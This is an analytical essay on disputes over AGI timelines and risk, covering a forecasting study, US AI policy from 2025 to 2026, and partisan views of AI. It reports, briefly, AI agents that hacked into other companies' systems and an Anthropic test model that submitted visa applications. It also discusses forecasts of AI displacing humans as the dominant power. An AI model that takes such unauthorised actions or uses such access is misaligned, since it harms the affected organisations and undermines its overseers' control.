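The question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. They gave this a 5% chance, and if it happened, the median sceptic's own forecast would rise to 1%. The question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The group gave this a 20% chance. If it happened, their median forecast would fall to 6%; otherwise, it would rise to about 32%.

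Each group gave much less weight to the other's authorities. News of a change of view among superforecasters removed 1.15% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 0.43% of the median concerned participant's. News of a change of view among alignment researchers removed 2.43% for the concerned group and nothing for the median sceptic. "They seem to think very differently to me," wrote a sceptic with the alias Gus, who saw no reason to follow researchers who had not been convincing in the first place. If the five researchers kept their present views, as both sides thought likely, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not react. The answer to this question would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the median sceptic and the median concerned participant.

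The finding could mean that people conform, so that they hold the views their friends and colleagues hold and would change their minds when the group does. It could also mean that people treat their peers as a source of information. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind by 2030, they have probably seen something important, and you would expect it to convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think information is the likelier explanation, but they leave the question to future work.

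Their questions cannot separate using peers as a source of information from conforming to them. In most futures where alignment researchers become less worried, something reassuring has happened, and a participant imagining that future will take it into account. It would help to ask participants what they would do if their peers changed their minds after seeing only evidence that the participants had already seen and rejected. Someone who uses peers for information should then move little, while a conformist would still move. Another possible explanation for the sceptics' answers is that nine of the eleven were superforecasters from the tournament, so the question was partly about themselves.

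Even if participants were only looking for information, they looked for it mostly on their own side. That can be sensible, since someone who thinks the other camp reasons badly has little reason to accept its conclusions. But it may also mean that new evidence persuades a camp only after some of its own respected members take it seriously, which they are unlikely to do if the whole camp has stopped paying attention.

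### Agreement about AGI, and 405 years of disagreement

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought AGI was likely by 2100. They forecast whether AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Each forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

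In follow-up calls and written comments, some sceptics explained why they expected a long delay. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that AI would need physical abilities to gain real power, and that these would take longer than cognitive ones. Some thought society might choose not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Answers to the question about displacement depend on more than capability, however, because someone could expect AI to surpass people in everything by 2050 and still expect people to stay in charge.

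At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups' totals were surprisingly close, but their timing was very different. (Each figure below is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

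| When AI first causes a severe outcome | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Nobody has shown that people can forecast even a century ahead, so the agreement over a thousand years may only mean that both sides ran out of reasons to be confident. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive are more informative. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1%, but most of them still expected AGI within the century. Unlike the worried experts, they thought AI would take a long time to go from matching people at most work to overpowering them, and that people would use the time to respond.

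Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One described the risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

### What counts as good evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived and assumed that a more intelligent newcomer is bad for everyone else.

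A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that the two sides were doing the same calculation in opposite directions. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, give each a probability and multiply them. Concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default, and the calculation cannot show which default is right.

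The two sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. Both groups thought there was a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a solution to the alignment problem that seemed sound in principle to most people who had thought about it carefully. If this happened, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not move.

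This explanation is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the four. It rests mainly on the researchers' reading of the participants' comments, and "worldview" is a natural name for whatever the other explanations fail to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know where these habits of reasoning come from, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possibilities. They noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which may be due to personality or only to the other group having busier jobs.

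### Who was missing

With eleven people on each side, one participant can change a median, and many of the questions ranked as better or worse cruxes were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also disagreed a good deal within each group. The researchers chose people who were far apart in their views and good at collaborating, so the study cannot show how polarised the field is or how a typical argument goes. Most of the concerned participants were recruited through the funder's recommendations or related networks, so a different funder might have found people who were worried for other reasons.

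The study was mainly about risk, so it offers only limited evidence about disputes over when AGI will arrive. Everyone who took part was willing to put a probability on extinction in 2100, which excluded critics who think such numbers are meaningless or that talk of extinction serves AI companies. These critics are among the people who disengage most completely, and a similar experiment with them might fail at the first question.

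Small changes in belief are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually run new studies together, whereas the institute's participants were arguing about the year 2100 and could not collect data from it.

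### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were known. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
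|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. In 2022, the superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts expected one in 2030. Nine of the eleven sceptics in the later experiment were superforecasters from this tournament, so the result reflects poorly on the sceptics.

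The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people had forecast the past three years and their estimates of any risk by 2100, so the results do not show that the concerned side is right about catastrophe. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, because the experts' optimism about technology made them less accurate elsewhere. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

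More answers will come in 2030, including most of those from the adversarial collaboration. One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

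## The White House: from dismissing imminent AGI in 2025 to a superintelligence accord in 2026

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment only had to revise their forecasts, but a government that expects AGI soon, or stops expecting it, also has to decide which companies to regulate, what to sell abroad and whom to hire. In March 2025 a former White House adviser described AGI as close. Five months later his successors called the idea of imminent AGI overhyped and disproved, and in September 2026 the president ordered officials to call AI "super intelligence". Over the same period the White House dismantled most federal oversight of advanced AI and then rebuilt some of it. The order of events mostly counts against the idea that the changing beliefs caused the changing policies.

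### An adviser who expected AGI but had no plan for it

Six weeks after Joe Biden left office, the *New York Times* published *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. Buchanan said Biden's administration had been preparing for something that would not arrive during its term but that the next administration would have to address.

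Ezra Klein, the interviewer, described the time frame as two to three years but found the policy discussion frustratingly vague. He asked why the administration had done so little to hold back what might be the most transformative technology in history if it was that close, and said that nearly everything it had asked of companies was voluntary. Buchanan replied that expecting AGI soon was consistent with having no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, because a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He made an exception for export controls on advanced chips, which he thought were clearly worth having early because they gave the government more time. He also pointed to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up to give its successors somewhere to start.

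One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought this calm showed that officials had not grasped what they claimed to believe, because anyone who had would want to ban or nationalise the work at once. The commenter doubted the AI companies' forecasts, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 called for decisive action. Buchanan may have been sincere and unsure what to do. Either way, officials had responded to a short timeline with chip controls, a small institute and some voluntary commitments.

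### Deregulation came before the disappointment

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office. Under that order, the government had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Three days later Trump told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that countries would win the future by building things and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI and promising to remove regulations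 that slowed American companies.

The administration also wanted to override state AI laws, which were filling part of the gap. The Senate kept such a measure out of Trump's tax and spending package in July 2025. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill in December, but Congress left the measure out of the final text. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported strong resistance from both parties. That month Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them.

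The administration had revoked Biden's order, renamed the institute, published its plan and lost its first fight over state laws before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so disappointment with the model cannot have caused any of these events.

### What Sacks and Krishnan said in August 2025

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a leap, but it was an incremental improvement on OpenAI's other recent models. Two days after its release, David Sacks, a technology investor serving as Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), he meant the story that one company's model would start improving itself, reach AGI in a rapid "takeoff" and leave every competitor behind.

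Sacks argued that the opposite was happening. He said the best models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking each other. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, so no single entity had all the power. Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, and he expected smaller firms to build specialised applications on top of the big general models. He also thought people were still in charge, because models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed someone to give them context, prompt them repeatedly and check the results. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". In the passages quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, he added that the race was highly dynamic, "so this could change".

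Most of this evidence is about how AGI might arrive rather than when. Everything Sacks wrote about competition would still be true if five companies all reached AGI within a few months of each other in 2028. His point about prompting and checking does bear on timing, since a system that needs constant supervision is not close to replacing its supervisor. But it described the models of August 2025 and was no reason to think the next ones would have the same limits.

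That same summer, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and said he would explain separately.

The two advisers had a reasonable case. People at AI companies had made confident short-range forecasts that failed. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and it was not. Talk of AGI also helped the companies raise money. Rules written for a machine nobody had built might regulate the wrong things and slow down useful products. Even Buchanan, who expected AGI, had not known which rules to write.

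### "Not this year" and "not for decades"

Krishnan's claim depends on what "imminent" means. If it means within about a year, GPT-5 was decent evidence for his claim, because it gave outsiders some idea of what OpenAI could build next. If it means within ten years, one model could not have proved him right or wrong. OpenAI had also released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement over the model before it, even though the improvement over GPT-4 was large.

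Critics said that officials had evidence against AGI arriving in 2026 but were making policy as though it could not arrive for decades. Gary Marcus's forecast illustrates the difference. Marcus, one of the best-known people to treat GPT-5 as a failure, wrote in the *New York Times* that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, but he estimated that it was about 8 to 15 years away. A government that accepted his forecast would expect AGI between 2033 and 2040, within the working lives of most of its staff.

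The most urgent question for policy is probably how likely AGI is in the next two or three years, since setting up a competent testing agency takes about that long. An official who cut their estimate from 20% to 10% after GPT-5 would have changed their mind a lot, but would still have most of the same reasons to prepare.

However, neither Sacks nor Krishnan said "decades" in these statements, and Sacks said explicitly that things could change. The critics inferred the longer timeline from the administration's conduct. Since that conduct had begun in January, it seems more likely that officials who already opposed regulation for other reasons mistakenly seized on a disappointing product as proof that they had been right.

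If beliefs about AGI timelines affected any policy, it was most likely chip exports. Buchanan valued chip controls because they bought time before something momentous. Krishnan, by contrast, said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that America would win if most of the world used American chips, models and applications. Selling advanced chips to a rival gives away part of a short lead if AGI is close, but can look like a gain in market share if it is far off. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. But Nvidia had lobbied for such sales and the government was to receive a quarter of the revenue, so the decision can be explained without any view about AGI.

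Congress, however, still wanted the Pentagon to study the prospect of AGI. The 2025 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, by the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, had proposed a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI and competition with China. The defence bill that left out the override of state laws also required a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would have to study technologies that could lead to AGI and consider how very capable systems would affect military operations. Trump signed the bill four months after Krishnan's post.

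### The turn after Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Someone who wanted to break into a bank or a power company could have used it to find a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, according to Axios.

By early May White House officials were considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new AI models before release. One option was a formal review, but some officials preferred a weaker system in which the government would see each model first but could not block it. The White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

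Trump chose a voluntary review system. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can submit these to the government before release, so that there is time to repair any flaws. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA decides using a secret benchmark it develops with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify. The order also set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and fix weaknesses in important software.

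Four days later, in a memorandum on national security, Trump told agencies to adopt AI faster and test it rigorously, and allowed them to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly went against administration policy. Klare connects the contract provision to a quarrel with Anthropic, which had tried to stop the Defense Department from using its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk".

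The White House did not present this as a change of position. Its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements. But a voluntary arrangement in which developers share safety information with the government is close to what Buchanan had described. The Biden administration arrived at such an arrangement while expecting AGI soon, and the Trump administration did so less than a year after its advisers had called AGI overhyped.

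Sacks had been partly right. In August 2025 he had offered the reassurance that no company would run away with the lead, and rivals did catch up with Mythos quickly. But in 2026 this close competition made the danger harder to contain, because restricting one company's model achieves little if several rivals will soon have the same abilities. Klare cites a former Pentagon official's warning that China might be closer to its own Mythos than American policymakers hoped. Sacks had also welcomed cheap open-source models with most of the capability of the best ones, but these would put the same tools within reach of many more people.

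A defender of the administration could say that it waited for evidence of a specific danger and then responded within months, instead of spending 2025 regulating a hypothetical one. This is the best argument for its behaviour, but it holds only if the government can still respond when the evidence arrives. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that the administration had earlier cut about a third of the staff of CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattack. A 75-day shutdown of its parent department then sent the remaining employees home. By May 2026 CISA was planning to hire more than 300 people. Trump had been shrinking the federal workforce in general, so the cuts don't show what anyone believed about AI, but they made waiting riskier.

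### A Republican proposal to prepare for AGI

Two weeks after the June order, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, drafted the most direct response to AGI of this period. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the following year's defence bill. He defined AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", and the domains he listed were mainly military concerns, including cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement.

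Under the amendment, the Pentagon would define several tiers of AGI, run war games about it, plan for a sudden crisis and work out how to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. A new group of analysts would track China's progress. The Pentagon would also assess whether to build AGI itself in a single, highly secure project. Harrigan gave no date for AGI, but the plan did not need one because militaries routinely prepare for events they think unlikely.

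Harrigan had already won five other amendments in the House Armed Services Committee, as his office announced on 5 June in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Secures Five Amendments During HASC Markup of FY27 NDAA* (2026). The AGI proposal came later and had to get past the House Rules Committee, which set a "structured rule" for the bill, meaning that members can vote only on amendments the committee selects. It is unclear whether the committee selected Harrigan's.

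### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Amodei then called for companies to slow down in developing new models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him. Trump dismissed these concerns as the work of "negative forces". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

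On 29 September Trump signed a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to hire independent auditors to assess whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to ensure that their AI would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also promised internal controls and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it some.

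On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allowed. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the stated reason was that the most advanced systems had outgrown the old term. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, a much higher level than AGI. Taken literally, the order meant that the White House had gone in thirteen months from denying that AGI was imminent to claiming that something more advanced already existed.

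The new name seems to be more a slogan than a forecast, and probably no one meant it literally. The order applies to websites, letters and reports, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains. In it, Trump also asked officials to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" afterwards. A government that believed it had discovered superintelligence would presumably already have a definition.

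Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton called AI both an opportunity and a threat, and said "the risk of not being first is high".

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and infrastructure risks, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and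 Michael took charge of building a reporting system. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

Members of the Force met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December, each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, it would set minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. These steps are modest, and all concern the behaviour of models that already exist.

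### What best explains the turn

AI's demonstrated ability to break into computers explains the timing and content of the new policies better than any change in AGI timelines. Officials began discussing vetting after Mythos, and the June order deals mainly with software flaws. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents had hacked into companies, and the companies that joined it promised to prevent such break-ins. People can worry about software flaws and hacking without having a view on AGI. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the policy turn came from fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and from a recognition that businesses and the military would be slow to adopt AI they could not trust. They did not mention a new forecast of AGI.

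Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in February 2026 that the politics had already shifted, mostly because capabilities were increasing. If he was right, Mythos accelerated a change that was already under way, but as a campaigner he had reason to think his side was winning.

Rivalry with China cannot explain the change by itself, because officials cited it both when they removed rules in 2025 and when they set up reviews in 2026. The rivalry does help explain why the reviews are voluntary and why nobody proposed a pause. It also made Mythos more alarming, since a rival with the same tool could attack American networks.

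Industry influence explains some of the same features. Sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid more drastic measures. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Krishnan, lists his earlier jobs at Microsoft, Facebook, Twitter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One would expect companies with friends in the White House to get light rules, and they did. But their influence does not explain why the rules became somewhat stricter in 2026, and the industry did not act as a bloc, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court for part of that year.

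Two critics of the AI industry think that belief in AGI had more influence in Washington than officials admitted. *The AGI Mythology*, by the research group AI Now Institute, argues that both Biden and Trump made the government the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. After the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario moved their dates back, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of the scenario's talking points had caught on in Washington. Both critics are right that a government can help companies build AGI whatever its advisers post on X. But the White House had reasons to support a large and growing industry even if AGI never comes, so its support is weak evidence of what officials believed.

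Personnel changes came too late to matter much. Krishnan announced his departure on 6 June, four days after the order, and Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that he gave no reason. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reports that before leaving he had helped arrange the early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The official who had declared imminent AGI disproved had therefore also helped the government examine new models before their public release. He could have done both without changing his mind about AGI, because a model that finds security flaws is dangerous whether or not it can do anything else.

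Officials' private beliefs about timelines may have mattered in ways not visible in their public statements, and their internal papers could still change this account. If those beliefs had an effect, it was probably on what the government did before Mythos. An administration that took seriously the possibility of very capable AI by 2027 would have had a reason in 2025 to arrange early access to new models and to protect the staff of its cyber agency. The administration began doing both after a company had built the model that worried it.

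## The American left's dismissal of AGI and the division on the right

The White House advisers who said in 2025 that imminent AGI had been disproved still had to deal with AI every day. In February 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans accused the American left of dismissing AI more completely. *The left is missing out on AI*, his essay in Transformer, argues that the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and so has ceded the debate about its future to the right. He blames the belief that language models only predict the next word, and writes that people who hold it treat questions about what AI can do, now or later, as settled.

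He quotes four left-wing magazines, *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*, that all describe language models as machines that calculate or rearrange words without understanding them. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Will Menaker, who hosts a popular left-wing podcast, responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first.

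Kagan-Kans chose these examples to make a point, so they cannot show how many people on the left agree. But they suggest that one description of AI has become standard among left-wing intellectuals. He traces it to academic critics, above all the linguist Emily Bender, whose ideas other writers sometimes repeat without crediting her. If he is right, much of the agreement comes from deference to these critics.

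### What the "stochastic parrots" paper argued

Bender published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2021 with the three colleagues who later joined her reply to the pause letter. Most of the paper is about the problems with making language models ever larger. Training them takes a lot of energy, and the people most hurt by climate change seldom benefit from the models. Text from the internet over-represents the people who post most and carries their prejudices. The datasets had also become too large for anyone to document. The four urged researchers to consider these problems before building a model and to choose its training data carefully.

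Bender and her co-authors used the parrot as an image for how a model produces text. They described the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms usually combine, without reference to meaning. On their account, meaning connects words to something outside language, such as an object or what a speaker wants a listener to understand, and a model trained only on text gets the words without that connection. Readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to there being a person behind a sentence. They warned that readers might wrongly trust fluent text that could be false or abusive and for which nobody was accountable.

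Lacking understanding in Bender's sense does not by itself limit what a model can do. A chess program doesn't understand what a king is, but it can beat every human player. A critic who claims that a model will never do a job because it lacks understanding must also show that the job requires it.

Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had made a similar claim in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts to answer them. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases an islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

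Today's chatbots can give a sensible answer to that question. A defender of the thought experiment could say that the octopus had overheard only two people, while chatbots learn from a vast amount of writing by people who know about bears and sticks. That is fair, but it means that text can contain much of what a useful answer needs, so the thought experiment gives little guidance about which tasks chatbots can't do.

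### What later training changed

In basic training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next one more probable. This sets the model's goal but not how the model achieves it. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Although the model had never seen a board, they found a record in its internal activity of which squares each side held. When they altered that record, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The experiment shows that a system trained only to predict can end up with a model of what the symbols describe. It does not prove that chatbots understand English, because a board of 64 squares is much simpler than the world.

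Companies have since added other kinds of training. Transformer mentions reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer, and "reasoning" models, which learn to work through a problem in steps. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. When Doctorow says that such a model calculates "the most probable word to go next", he describes how it still produces text, one word at a time, but leaves out what the company trained it to do.

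An AI system's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws are hard to reconcile with descriptions of AI that use the word "only" to dismiss its abilities. Whether either system understood anything is still open to argument, but the answer makes little difference to a bank whose software has a flaw.

Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete argument to an old conservative argument about the climate, that carbon dioxide cannot matter much because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. In both cases, people take a description of a mechanism as proof that its effects are small. The comparison works for what AI can already do, but it is unfair to people who doubt that AGI is coming, because they are not rejecting a scientific consensus. The AI Now Institute points out that in the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial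 Intelligence, 84% of respondents thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient for AGI.

### Why the critics object to talk of AGI

AI Now mainly objects that AGI is a goal so large and so vague that it can justify almost any harm today, which is why the group calls it "the argument to end all other arguments". This objection does not depend on the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve the problem. AI Now answers that climate policy lacks political will and international cooperation, and that calling AGI the solution hides this. A government could use the same reasoning to excuse cutting its science budget, since AGI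 would soon make the discoveries, or failing to regulate the products already on sale.

According to AI Now, the promise of AGI also keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. It points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. It also argues that talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in schools. But if AI is about to transform everything, its builders start to look like experts on nursing and schools too, and workers are seen as people the change happens to.

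Most of this would still hold if AGI were five years away, since nurses would still know things about patients that programmers do not. AI Now is less convincing when it infers from who profits from a forecast that the forecast is wrong. Oil companies profit from predicting that demand for oil will rise, and those predictions are sometimes right. AI Now also claims that the people who most fear extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, but it offers no way to measure this.

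Doctorow's speech "The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI", published in December 2025, is mainly about work. He calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a person who assists a machine a reverse centaur. He thinks AI cannot do most people's jobs, but that salesmen will persuade employers to replace workers with it anyway. He expects the few who remain to have to check the machine's output faster than anyone can, and take the blame for what they miss. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly treat "AI" as a marketing term and urge readers to ask what a given system automates and who benefits.

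Kagan-Kans is right that the American left has withdrawn from the question of what to do if AI systems keep getting better, but he overstates its disengagement from AI more broadly. People on the left write books about AI, organise workers against it and oppose its data centres.

The narrower question matters for the left's own aims. A union that accepts Doctorow's account can tell a hospital that replacing radiologists will harm patients, because the software makes mistakes. This argument fails if the software comes to make fewer mistakes than the radiologists. The union would then need a different demand, perhaps a share of the savings or a shorter working week, and would need to have started preparing while the software was still bad.

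Bernie Sanders, the country's best-known left-wing politician, accepts the left's account of corporate power and still expects rapid progress in AI. Kagan-Kans treats him as an isolated exception on the left. In October 2025 his Senate staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got the figure partly by asking ChatGPT which jobs machines could do, so it is not worth much as a forecast. In December he called for a halt to new data centres.

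By November 2026 more progressives had joined Sanders. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called that month's election results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". A few days earlier, House progressives had introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the AI bubble burst, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Progressives in Congress seem to be preparing for two different outcomes, a major upheaval caused by AI and the collapse of an AI bubble.

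### The camps on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a right that takes AI seriously but is divided over what to do about it. Those it calls "Skeptics" tend to be religious or populist. They worry about jobs, children, local communities and the power of a few technology companies, and they want limits on data centres and on minors' use of chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent, and the governors of Florida and Utah have voiced similar concerns. The strategist Steve Bannon warns of "technofeudalism". Many Skeptics admire the Pope's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, and remember how factory towns lost jobs to globalisation.

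The "techno-optimists" are few but rich and close to power. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. They expect cures for diseases and much faster growth, believe that America is in a race with China, and want Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Most elected Republicans belong to neither camp. They favour business, dislike regulation and usually side with the optimists, but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their electricity. Their support has limits, however, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban on state AI laws.

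On the right, people's beliefs about AGI's arrival are a poor guide to their camp or the policy they want. Sacks mocked the idea of a rapid takeoff. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works for OpenAI, belongs to the same camp but has written that "we are living through a takeoff" and that he finds it exciting. Some of the Skeptics also expect very powerful machines. Bannon signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and Hawley co-sponsored a bill that year to make developers submit advanced systems for federal testing.

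### Whether voters have divided by party

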